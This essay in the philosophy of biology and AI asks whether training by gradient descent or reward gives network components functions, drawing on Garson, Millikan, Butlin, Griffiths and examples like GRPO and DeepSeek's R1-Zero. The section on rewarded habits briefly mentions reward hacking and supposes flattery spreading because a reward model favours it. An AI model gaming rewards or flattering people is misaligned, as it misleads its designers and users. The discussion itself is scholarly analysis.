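Its main argument against historical functions is that researchers don't want to know about them. People who study the inside of a network usually want to predict its failures or make it more useful, so they need to know how its parts contribute to the present task, which may differ from what training stabilized. This is a good reason to use deployment functions in engineering, but it does not show that historical functions do not exist. A doctor can study how a heart works now without denying that it has an evolutionary history.

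The account also has trouble explaining malfunction. If a component has the function of tracking dates only because it contributes by tracking them, it seems to lose that function when it stops tracking them. According to the abstract, a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic" contribution, but the account needs a definition of "characteristic". If a characteristic contribution is what such components typically do, Millikan's example of the mating display that typically fails is a problem. If it is what the component did in the past, the account depends on history after all, though that history could begin when people start using the network and need not include its training.

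## A model trained by reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries an output, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more or less likely to produce that output again. It is not shown the correct output. This is the form of machine training closest to how Skinner's rat learned.

### One update with two actions

Suppose a program can do only two things, A and B. It keeps a score for each, a and b, and the probability that it does A is

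eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where e is about 2.718. Both scores start at zero, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The program picks an action at random, receives a reward, and then changes both scores:

change for the action it tried = learning rate × reward × (1 − that action's probability)

change for the other action = −learning rate × reward × that action's probability

Suppose the model tries A and gets a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. A's score rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and B's falls by 0.05. The probability of A is now about 0.525 and that of B about 0.475. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls.

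Reward can't strengthen an action that the program never tries, whereas training on given answers can strengthen a right answer that the program has never produced. Suppose A always earns 1 and B earns nothing. If A has a probability of only 0.01, trying it once raises its score by 0.099, but this happens on average once in a hundred attempts, so the average gain per attempt is about 0.001. When A has a probability of 0.5, the average gain is 0.025. A good action therefore spreads slowly while it is rare and faster once it is fairly common, as a useful gene does.

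The rule also allows something like drift. If both actions always earn 1, whichever the program happens to try gains on the other, and A can become much more common than B by luck. A would then have no function on a selected-effects theory, like an axon that wins a muscle fibre by chance. Designers usually reduce this drift by subtracting an average reward from each reward. An action then gains only if it earns more than average, so neither of two equally good actions gains on the other.

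In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) see a deep formal connection between reinforcement learning and evolution. They describe a simpler rule in which each success adds weight to the response that achieved it, and a response's probability is its share of the total weight. If two responses each have a weight of 1 and a success adds 1 to the first, its probability rises from a half to two thirds. The same calculation describes a population in which successful individuals have more offspring of their own type.

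They apply this comparison to next-word prediction, where it fits badly, because pre-training does not involve sampling a word at random and then testing whether it succeeds. The comparison fits training by reward much better, but even there the shared mathematics does not show that anything in the machine is a population. A probability can rise and fall in the same way as a gene's frequency without there being any individuals.

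### Scoring answers against one another

Language models learn from reward in much the same way, except that an action is now a word or a whole answer. The average to subtract has to come from somewhere. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard method, a second network called the critic estimates how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the program compares the answers with one another:

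scaled score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose the model gives four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets a scaled score of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update then tends to make answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely (*SmartThinker*, 2026).

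How much an answer gains therefore depends on the other answers in its group. If three of the four answers had been right, each of them would have scored only 0.58, and the wrong one would have scored −1.73. If all four had been right, none would have gained anything.

DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero, a model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training started from DeepSeek-V3 after pre-training and used no examples of worked reasoning. Simple rules checked whether the final answer was right and whether the model had set out its reasoning in the required format. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the run's 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The answers also became much longer, and the model increasingly checked its steps and tried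 alternative approaches, although nobody had rewarded these habits directly.

Group-based scoring is still widely used in 2026. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO as a foundational algorithm for training models to reason. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from October, still adopts it but does not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so can exaggerate small differences between rewards. A survey by Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, covers many other variants, including methods for models that use tools over many turns and hybrids in which a teacher model also gives feedback.

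Most variants still need the model to succeed sometimes. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if every answer to a hard question is wrong, there is no success to reinforce. One variant, DAPO, leaves such questions out. Skinner noticed the same limitation in animals.

### Whether the answers or the dispositions compete

In Garson's *Functions and Populations* (2024), trial-and-error learning is one of the processes that create functions, so one would expect training by reward to create them too. But the theory also requires a population whose members share resources. In GRPO, those members could be the model's answers or the lasting dispositions that produce them.

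The 16 answers to a question seem to be candidates for selection, because they are of the same type, exist together and affect one another's scores. The model does not store them, so none outlasts the others in it. If they differ in success, it must be in how many copies they leave.

A rewarded answer makes similar answers more likely, so it might count as their ancestor, as a rat's first rewarded press might be the ancestor of later presses. But an answer thousands of words long will hardly ever recur word for word. Habits recur instead, such as checking a result by a different method. The model's weights also produce all the answers, as the same bone marrow produces all of a person's red blood cells.

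Training with a critic gives another reason not to treat the answers as the population. It scores each answer against the critic's estimate, and the other answers in the batch do not affect the score. DeepSeek dropped the critic to simplify training and save resources, and it would be strange if that decision determined whether checking a result had a function.

The dispositions are better candidates. They exist together and last from one update to the next. The model can give only one answer per attempt, so attempts are a limited resource. If a disposition to guess produces the answer in most of them, a disposition to check has few chances to earn a reward and become stronger. This is close to what Garson requires.

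With Skinner's rat, it was unclear whether pressing the lever weakened any other disposition or just took up time. In the two-action program, B's score falls as A's rises, so the competing disposition does weaken. In training by reward, the winning disposition gains because the model acted on it and the result brought more reward than the alternatives. This is a reply to the objection that the fall in B's score is only arithmetic, since it also happens in training on given answers.

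The two-action program stores its scores separately, but in a language model the same weights contribute to checking, guessing and everything else. It may therefore be hard to say how many dispositions the model has. It may also be hard to count an infant's dispositions to cry in different ways, but Garson says these have functions without requiring anyone to find them in the brain first.

### What a rewarded habit is for

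Habits can also spread without helping the model earn reward. According to *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of training methods, GRPO gives the same score to every token in an answer, which makes it very hard to tell which tokens deserve the credit. If a right answer contains an irrelevant remark, the remark becomes more likely too. Similarly, a useless gene can spread because it lies next to a useful one.

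Over many updates, a remark that makes no difference should appear about equally often in better and worse answers to the same question, so training should strengthen it about as much as it weakens it. A habit that helps should keep getting stronger. But it is hard to tell the two apart by looking at the trained model. At one point in R1-Zero's training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model reconsidered its work. If reconsidering led to more right answers, then producing right answers is its function. The word "wait" may have contributed, or it may only have accompanied the reconsidering.

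A habit's function also depends on what earned the reward, which may not be what the designers wanted. R1-Zero's reward depended on the final answer and the format, so faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right number earned as much reward as a correct proof. In training the later model R1, DeepSeek also used reward models, networks that score answers for qualities such as helpfulness. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its designers want. *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a system that monitors training partly to detect reward hacking.

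Suppose flattery spreads because a reward model scores it highly. On Garson's theory the flattery is a success, but it is a failure if functions come from the designers' purposes. The same is true of the network that learned to recognise a hospital's scanner instead of a disease.

### Butlin's argument that reward creates goals

The functions described so far belong to a model's habits. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning also gives the model as a whole goals, which make it an agent in a minimal sense. He argues that supervised learning, or training on given answers, does not. He starts from Dretske's account of how learning recruits inner states to control behaviour, but thinks this account makes agency too easy to achieve.

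Butlin's counterexample is AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on labelled pictures to sort images into 1,000 categories. After training, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". Because of that correlation, training has preserved the weights responsible for the output. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, so labelling a picture should count as one of its actions. Butlin finds this implausible because AlexNet does not pursue any goal.

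He compares AlexNet with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. AlexNet's feedback includes the correct label, but DQN receives only the change in the game's score. Unlike the label AlexNet outputs, DQN's move also affects what the system is shown next, so a move that earns nothing can still be valuable if it leads to a position where the system can score.

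DQN can learn such moves because it estimates how much reward will follow each move, including later rewards. After a move, it corrects the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(now) is the estimate for the move it has just made, Q(next) is the estimate for the best move in the new position, and γ is a number that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose a move earns nothing and has an estimate of 0, but makes possible another move with an estimate of 10. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for the first move therefore rises, although that move earned nothing itself. The noise of the magazine could reward a press in Skinner's box for a similar reason.

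Butlin calls a move's contribution to later success its instrumental value. On his view, an agent must have learned to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, and the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. The learning must use information about what the system's outputs lead to, and its function must be to increase reward over a whole episode, such as a game.

By this standard, the two-action program is not an agent, because its choices do not change the situation it faces next. If action A prevails because it earns more reward, A can have the function of earning reward, but the program has no goal. A robot with a ready-made program for crossing a maze is not an agent either, because it has not learned the moves that get it to the exit.

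Butlin also considers a mimic, a second network trained on recordings of DQN's moves until it plays in the same way. He denies that the mimic is an agent. Its moves are useful, but its training only compared them with the recorded moves, whereas DQN's learning depended on how useful its moves were. DQN itself remains an agent even if it stops learning after training, because its moves still result from the right kind of process.

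It may seem odd that two systems with the same behaviour differ in this way. Someone might prefer to look at how a system reasons when it acts. Butlin replies that this would not distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning then. But this reply does not show that the history of learning is what matters, and it is less convincing for a mimic that has learned to work out the consequences of its moves.

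### Language models trained in both ways

Butlin denies that a language model with only pre-training is an agent. When the model writes a long text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. But in pre-training its predictions never affected its later inputs, so it could not learn to exploit this effect. He mentions that some models receive further training by reinforcement learning, but does not say whether that makes them agents.

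For R1-Zero, the answer depends on what counts as an output. If an output is a whole response, R1-Zero resembles the two-action program, because its response to one question does not affect the next question. If an output is a single token, each token changes the input for all later ones, and the reward depends on the result they lead to. The second description seems better, because the model computes one token at a time, and a line that checks an earlier step is useful mainly for its effect on what the model writes afterwards.

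GRPO gives every token the score of the finished answer, whereas DQN estimates the value of each move. Butlin does not require a system to make estimates like DQN's. He also accepts Monte Carlo control, a simpler method that averages the total reward that followed each action without tracking the situations in between. GRPO learns from consequences in a similar way.

Some language models learn by acting on something outside their own text, and this training fits Butlin's conditions well. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained small language models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. When the model opens a cupboard or clicks on a product, it changes what it will read next. A sceptic could still say that a model's own text is not an environment,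 but that objection does not apply to models trained this way. Butlin himself denies that a translation program is an agent if it compares several possible sentences before choosing one, because its outputs are whole sentences.

Fan and Liu's method also compares individual steps with one another, so the engineers have to decide which steps belong to the same population. If the program compares all steps from similar situations, it may compare actions with very different histories, but if it requires matching histories, many steps will have no competitors. An ecologist makes a similar choice when drawing a boundary around a population of wolves. Unlike the ecologist's boundary, which doesn't affect the wolves, the engineers' choice becomes part of the training program and affects which actions become more likely.

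DeepSeek's R1 is a harder case because its training alternated between given answers and rewards. DeepSeek first trained a model on a few thousand examples of reasoning, then trained it with rewards using GRPO. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek used this model to generate about 600,000 examples of reasoning. It then went back to the original pre-trained model, trained that on about 800,000 examples, including these 600,000, and finished with another stage of GRPO.

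Just before the final stage, the model was largely what Butlin calls a mimic. It had learned to reason from the answers of a model trained by reward, but its own weights had not been trained that way. On his view, agency develops gradually, as learning of the right kind explains more of what a system does, so the model would have started to become an agent during the 1,700 updates of the final stage. DeepSeek also trained smaller models to imitate R1's reasoning. If they learned only from R1's answers, they are not agents, however similar their own answers are.

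The mimics might still have acquired functions through copying. DeepSeek used rejection sampling, generating many answers and keeping only those that passed a check. Suppose answers with a certain way of verifying a result passed more often, and the new model learned this habit from them. The habit would then be a copy of earlier instances, and it would exist partly because those instances led to right answers. That seems to give it a direct proper function by Millikan's definition. It may not count as a function on Garson's theory, because the answers did not compete if the program judged each one separately. His theory has the same difficulty with the desert plants that shared no resources.

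Some newer methods have features of both categories. In the hybrids Shen and colleagues describe, the model produces its own answers and receives a reward, but a teacher model also gives detailed feedback on them. The model's outputs affect its later inputs, as Butlin requires, but part of the feedback is closer to instruction. His two kinds of training may be better understood as two ends of a range.

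### From functions to goals

On Butlin's view, both kinds of training can create functions. He follows Shea, whose account does not require a population. AlexNet's inner states can therefore have the function of helping to classify images. But something can, like a heart, have a function without having a goal.

The same is true of functions that belong to a whole system. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that later training can change what a language model is for, and compare this with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, and the manufacturer then developed it as a toy, adding colours and moulds. They think a model trained to answer questions is similarly more than a word predictor. This is a reasonable argument about function, but something can gain a new function without gaining any goals, as Play-Doh did.

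Inferring goals from functions requires a further premise. Butlin's premise is that a system has a goal if its learning uses information about the consequences of its outputs and changes the system in ways that tend to increase its reward over an episode. If R1-Zero learned this way, its goal was to obtain reward. Without the premise, we can conclude only that its habit of checking has the function of producing right answers.

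Butlin supports the premise by pointing to what it explains. We can explain one of DQN's moves by its contribution to the final score, and this explanation is about the whole system, because the whole system plays the game. It also gives a standard by which the move can be a mistake. But Butlin uses "goal" in a thin sense, and does not claim that such a system has a goal in mind or that its behavior is what psychologists call goal-directed rather than habitual.

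Other accounts of agency would replace the premise. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. DQN is a doubtful case by that standard, because it estimates the value of its moves without predicting their effects. A mimic could qualify if it had learned to make such predictions. Butlin thinks prediction is an important step towards agency, but that a system must also be able to evaluate the outcomes it predicts and choose accordingly.

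Hamidi and Deacon, who are sympathetic to comparisons between learning and evolution, think evolutionary theory alone cannot explain what an agent is. They believe an account of agency must begin with the physics of how living things sustain and reproduce themselves. R1-Zero does not sustain or reproduce itself, so if they are right, it could have many habits with functions and still have no goals.

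## Time, rounds and other differences among the cases

The processes described so far differ in much more than duration. The table's figures for machine training count weight updates, which are rounds of selection only if something undergoes selection during them.

| Case | Clock time | Rounds | Copying | Variants that exist together | Shared resource | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever press | Minutes to about two hours | 1 to 4 rewards | Disputed | Yes, behaviours | The rat's time | Mostly blind |
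| Antibodies | About three weeks | 8 or 9 | Yes | Yes, B cells | Help from T cells | Blind |
| Synapses (axons on a muscle fibre) | About two weeks | One contest, with many small takeovers | Doubtful | Yes, axons | Sites on the fibre | Partly guided by activity |
| Rocks on a beach | Up to thousands of years | No distinct rounds | No | Yes, rocks | Usually none | Blind |
| Gradient descent on given answers (DeepSeek-V3) | Under two months | About 240,000 corrections | Not of circuits | Sometimes, circuits | The remaining error | Directed |
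| Training by reward (R1-Zero) | Weeks or months at most | 10,400 updates | Not of dispositions | Yes, dispositions | Attempts | Trials at random, corrections calculated |

The time for the rat leaves out its preliminary sessions, and the number of rounds for antibodies is extrapolated from three days of measurements. Even so, the rocks clearly have the longest history, and hardly anybody believes they have functions.

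### Time, rounds and the strength of selection

Selection can take many years but few rounds, or the reverse. How much it changes a population also depends on its strength, meaning how much better one variant does than another in each round.

Suppose that a variant makes up 1 in 10,000 of a population, so its odds are 1 to 9,999. Each round of selection multiplies these odds by 1 + s, where s measures the strength of selection. For the variant to reach 9,999 in 10,000, its odds have to become 9,999 to 1, an increase of about a hundred million times. The number of rounds this takes is

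rounds = ln(9,999²) / ln(1 + s) ≈ 18.4 / ln(1 + s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If s is 0.01, the change takes about 1,850 rounds. If s is 1, so that the odds double every time, it takes about 27.

Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes go through 1,850 generations in 26 days, while animals that breed once a year take 27 years to go through 27. Weak selection among the bacteria could therefore finish long before strong selection among the animals, so the length of a process in days or years is a poor measure of how much selection took place.

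The number of rounds is not a sufficient criterion either. To make the same change in eight or nine rounds, B cells would have to multiply a variant's odds by about eight to ten in each round. If each of DeepSeek-V3's 240,000 corrections counted as a round, an advantage of less than 0.01 percent per round would be enough. This is only an illustration, because advantages in training are not constant. But it would be strange to call training short in rounds, since 240,000 human generations, at 25 years each, would take six million years.

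A variant can acquire a function without taking over a population or even becoming more common. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, makes this point with a standard model of animal conflict. The population begins as "Doves", which settle disputes by posturing and retreat from any serious attack. "Hawks", which fight, then arrive and spread until the harm from their injuries cancels out what they gain. The Doves decline, but some remain because they avoid injury. Avoiding injury therefore becomes a function of their behaviour while that behaviour is becoming rarer.

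### Whether any theory sets a minimum

Garson's 2019 book comes closest to setting a minimum in the selected-effects literature when it mentions "a few rounds of selection". He does not say how many he means. If he meant at least two or three, some of his own examples might not qualify. Twenty of Skinner's rats pressed the lever at nearly their full rate after one reward. When two axons compete for a muscle fibre, the competition ends once one of them withdraws.

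It seems better to read the phrase loosely. In the book, Garson uses it to explain that his theory is historical, not to set a threshold. His 2017 and 2024 definitions give no number. In *How to be a function pluralist*, he also denies that trial-and-error learning must proceed gradually over many trials to count as selection.

An objector could still propose a minimum, such as a hundred rounds. This would rule out new functions for antibodies and lever presses, but it would not exclude training if corrections count as rounds. If they don't count, training may have no rounds at all, which is a different problem from having too few.

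### Why only recent selection may matter

Some philosophers have included a time limit in their definitions of function, but this limit counts against the objection. Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 that a trait's function depends on why selection has favoured it in the recent past. Griffiths had defended a similar view. Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, calls such theories "modern history" views and describes three reasons for them.

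Selection may originally have favoured a trait for something other than its present function. Feathers may first have spread because they kept animals warm, and bones because they stored phosphates. The organs that some eels use to stun their prey may once have only sensed it. A theory that based a trait's function on its origin could therefore assign it the wrong function.

Biologists also distinguish between asking what a trait's function is and asking how it evolved. This distinction would be hard to maintain if functions depended on a trait's whole evolutionary history. Godfrey-Smith holds that a functional explanation is a narrower kind of evolutionary explanation, which refers only to recent selection.

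The remaining reason is that some traits, called vestiges, have lost their functions. Eyes helped the ancestors of animals that live in dark caves to see. If any past selection were enough to give a trait a function, these animals' eyes would still have the function of seeing. Griffiths makes the same point about the human appendix, which presumably did something useful for our distant ancestors.

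If these philosophers are right, most of the heart's history does not contribute to its present function. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because, in recent generations, animals whose hearts pumped badly left fewer offspring. If hearts had originally spread for some other reason, their function today would be the same. Contrasting the heart's hundreds of millions of years with a two-month training run is therefore misleading.

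Godfrey-Smith does not say how recent the selection has to be. Griffiths counts selection as recent if it occurred within the last evolutionarily significant period, which he defines as one long enough for a useless trait to start degenerating, given the mutation rate and population size. This period could be short for bacteria and very long for elephants.

### When selection has stopped

The same view creates a difficulty for networks. Developers usually fix a model's weights before they release it, which ends whatever selection took place in training, but people may use the model for years afterward. If functions require recent selection, the model's circuits might gradually lose their functions even though nothing in the model has changed.

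Godfrey-Smith accepts a consequence of this kind for living things. He grants that traits may be "retained largely through various kinds of inertia", and says that many claims about their functions would then be false. A released model's circuits do persist through inertia, because nothing alters them.

However, selection also stops in some of the biological cases. Competition at a muscle fibre ends once a single axon remains, and competition between the inputs from a cat's two eyes has largely ended by adulthood. Memory B cells can survive for decades after the infection in which selection favoured their ancestors. An old mouse's motor connections still have the function of moving its muscles, even though they last competed long ago.

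These cases differ from the penguin's flippers, which lost the function of flying. Flippers kept varying from one generation to the next, but selection for flight stopped because variants that were better for flight no longer had an advantage. On the muscle fibre, selection stopped because there were no more variants to choose from, and the connection kept doing what had made it successful. A released model resembles the muscle fibre in this respect.

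Griffiths's way of measuring recency gives the right result here. No variants arise in a model with fixed weights, so a circuit would never degenerate, even if it became useless. The last significant period therefore always extends back into training, and the circuit keeps its function. The same reasoning applies to a memory cell if we count cell generations instead of years, because the cell has hardly divided since its ancestors competed.

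But Griffiths's measure makes functions too permanent. Suppose the hospital has scrapped the scanner that left a mark on its images. A circuit that training kept for detecting the mark would still have that function for as long as the weights stayed the same. It seems more natural to call the circuit a vestige, like the eyes of a cave animal.

Schwartz's theory allows for this. He points out that many useful traits may not have been under recent selection for their useful effects, because earlier selection may have removed nearly all the variation in them. Selection can even favour genes that protect an important trait from mutations. In one experiment on fruit flies, the traits that mattered most to survival and reproduction varied least after researchers introduced random genetic changes.

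Selection may also maintain a trait for a different effect. Researchers who expected a gene called Syk to matter for B cells bred mice without it. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because their blood vessels had not developed properly. Selection may therefore preserve the gene for its effect on blood vessels, regardless of its effect on the immune system.

On Schwartz's account, a trait has the function F if natural selection favoured it for doing F at some time and doing F has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction. The selection need not be recent.

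Schwartz wrote about organisms, but one could adapt his account to networks by replacing survival and reproduction with success at the task people use the model for. A circuit that training selected for tracking dates would keep that function as long as tracking dates helped the model answer questions. The circuit for the scrapped scanner would lose its function, as would a circuit that helped to predict words in pre-training but contributes nothing to the finished chatbot. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* also ties functions to present use, but unlike Schwartz, it does not require past selection.

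Memory cells are a problem for this account. A cell may descend from cells that helped to fight an infection forty years ago but not have met the antigen since, in which case its receptor has not recently contributed anything by binding it. Yet the point of keeping such a cell is that it can respond if the infection returns. A circuit for a rare emergency that has not occurred since the model's release would raise the same problem. Schwartz leaves "recently" undefined and could stretch it to cover such cases, but the scanner might then count as recent too. A better test may be whether the circumstances in which the trait was useful could return.

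Butlin uses similar reasoning when he counts a system trained by reward as an agent even after it stops learning. Past learning still explains its outputs, just as past selection still explains why a circuit is there.

### Which precedent answers which version of the objection

If the objection is only that training takes too little time, the lever press and the antibodies are counterexamples. The antibodies are the better precedent because they acquire new functions even by Millikan's standard.

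The objection that training has too few rounds fails for similar reasons. B cells need at most eight or nine rounds, and one may be enough, judging by the lever press and the muscle fibre. But these cases cannot show that a correction of the weights counts as a round, which depends on whether circuits or dispositions compete during training. The evidence that they compete is better for training by reward than for gradient descent on given answers, where it comes from small networks.

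Antibodies do not help answer the objection that nothing in training has offspring, because B cells copy their genes. The relevant precedent is a synapse that outlasts its rival, but this will persuade only people who already accept that retention can give something a function. Others could appeal to derived functions instead, as Roloff does.

The traditional theorist has another option once a company releases a model and copies its weights onto many machines. Each copy of a circuit is a reproduction of the original. If the original helped the model do well in tests, and the company released the model for that reason, the copy exists partly because of what the original did. That arguably satisfies Millikan's definition. The company also copies useless circuits, but not because of anything they did, so they would have no function.

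None of the biological precedents fully answers the objection that training is quick because it does not search blindly. In the program with two actions, A and B, suppose A starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the learning rate is 0.1. If each correction gives A as the right answer, A's probability rises to a half after about 50 corrections. If the program has to try A by chance before a reward can strengthen it, the same change takes more than 50,000 attempts on average.

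In the biological cases, no process uses a correct answer supplied in advance to calculate the right change. Training by reward is closer to these cases, although the program still calculates how to change each weight to make a rewarded answer more likely.

Direction still allows some kinds of function, though. Garson notes that even if the antigen had moulded antibodies, as Pauling believed, they could have had functions. Those functions would have been derived from the mechanism that made the antibodies. If training on given answers is a form of instruction, a network's functions could be derived in the same way.

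Griffiths's account of artefacts may also help. He thinks a designer who chooses among several possible designs is selecting among hypothetical alternatives. The tapered tail of an old racing car can have the function of reducing drag even if neither it nor any earlier tail reduced drag, because the designer believed that it would. Gradient descent similarly makes a change because of its calculated effect, before the change has done anything. But Griffiths's explanation depends on the designer's beliefs, and gradient descent has no beliefs.

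Doubts about whether training provides the required history of selection do not always lead to the conclusion that networks have no functions. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that language models have serious difficulty meeting this requirement. It still concludes that the internal features of a pre-trained model represent which words tend to occur together, and that later training redirects them towards human beliefs. On this view, the history of training limits what the features represent.

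### Having a stake in survival

Rats, mice and kittens also have a stake in surviving, which networks seem to lack. An animal that fails to find food will die, but nothing bad happens to a network that predicts the wrong word. Cojocariu holds that the connection between language and the world depends on an organism's "concern-laden" encounters with its surroundings. His argument is about meaning, but one could make a similar argument about functions, that a heart that stops is failing because its stopping is bad for the animal.

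Some selected-effects theories do include a condition of roughly this kind. Neander's theory requires that a part contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors. Godfrey-Smith's definition, which Schwartz quotes, applies to components of "biologically real systems" and requires that earlier components contributed to the fitness of those systems. A circuit in a network meets neither condition, however long the network is trained.

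Neither Millikan's definition nor Garson's has such a condition. Garson even allows an addict's reward system to have a function that works against the addict's interest in surviving.

Griffiths describes functions that benefit something other than the organism. Some genes interfere with cell division so that they end up in more than their share of the sex cells. One gene persists this way in house mice despite disastrous effects on animals that inherit two copies. He says its ability to interfere with cell division has a function for the gene but not for the mouse. Similarly, the galls on an oak tree have a function for the wasps whose genes produce them but not for the tree.

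A gene has a stake of its own only in the thin sense that it can leave more or fewer copies, and in that sense a circuit that can outlast its rivals or disappear has one too. If having a stake means that something matters to the thing itself, then genes, synapses and B cells all lack one.

A more careful objector would say that synapses and B cells belong to animals, and that the animals have the stake. This is true of every within-lifetime case, so none of these cases can show that selection would confer functions without an animal. The best counterexamples are artefacts, such as a broken corkscrew, which is still supposed to remove corks although it has no interest in doing so. But its makers and users do have interests, and the objector could accept that a network has functions in the same way, as it does on the deployment account.

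Anyone who wants Garson's theory to require a stake needs a reason. We can show that the history of the surviving connection in Garson and Papineau's rat meets all three requirements for a function without mentioning what is good for the rat. By the reasoning of the parity argument, requiring a stake would be as arbitrary as requiring copying.

The condition would have the advantage of excluding rocks, clay crystals and ball bearings more reliably than Garson's appeal to common resources does. But its defender would have to explain what a stake is without relying on the idea of a function, and decide whether a gene that spreads at the expense of the mouse carrying it has a stake.
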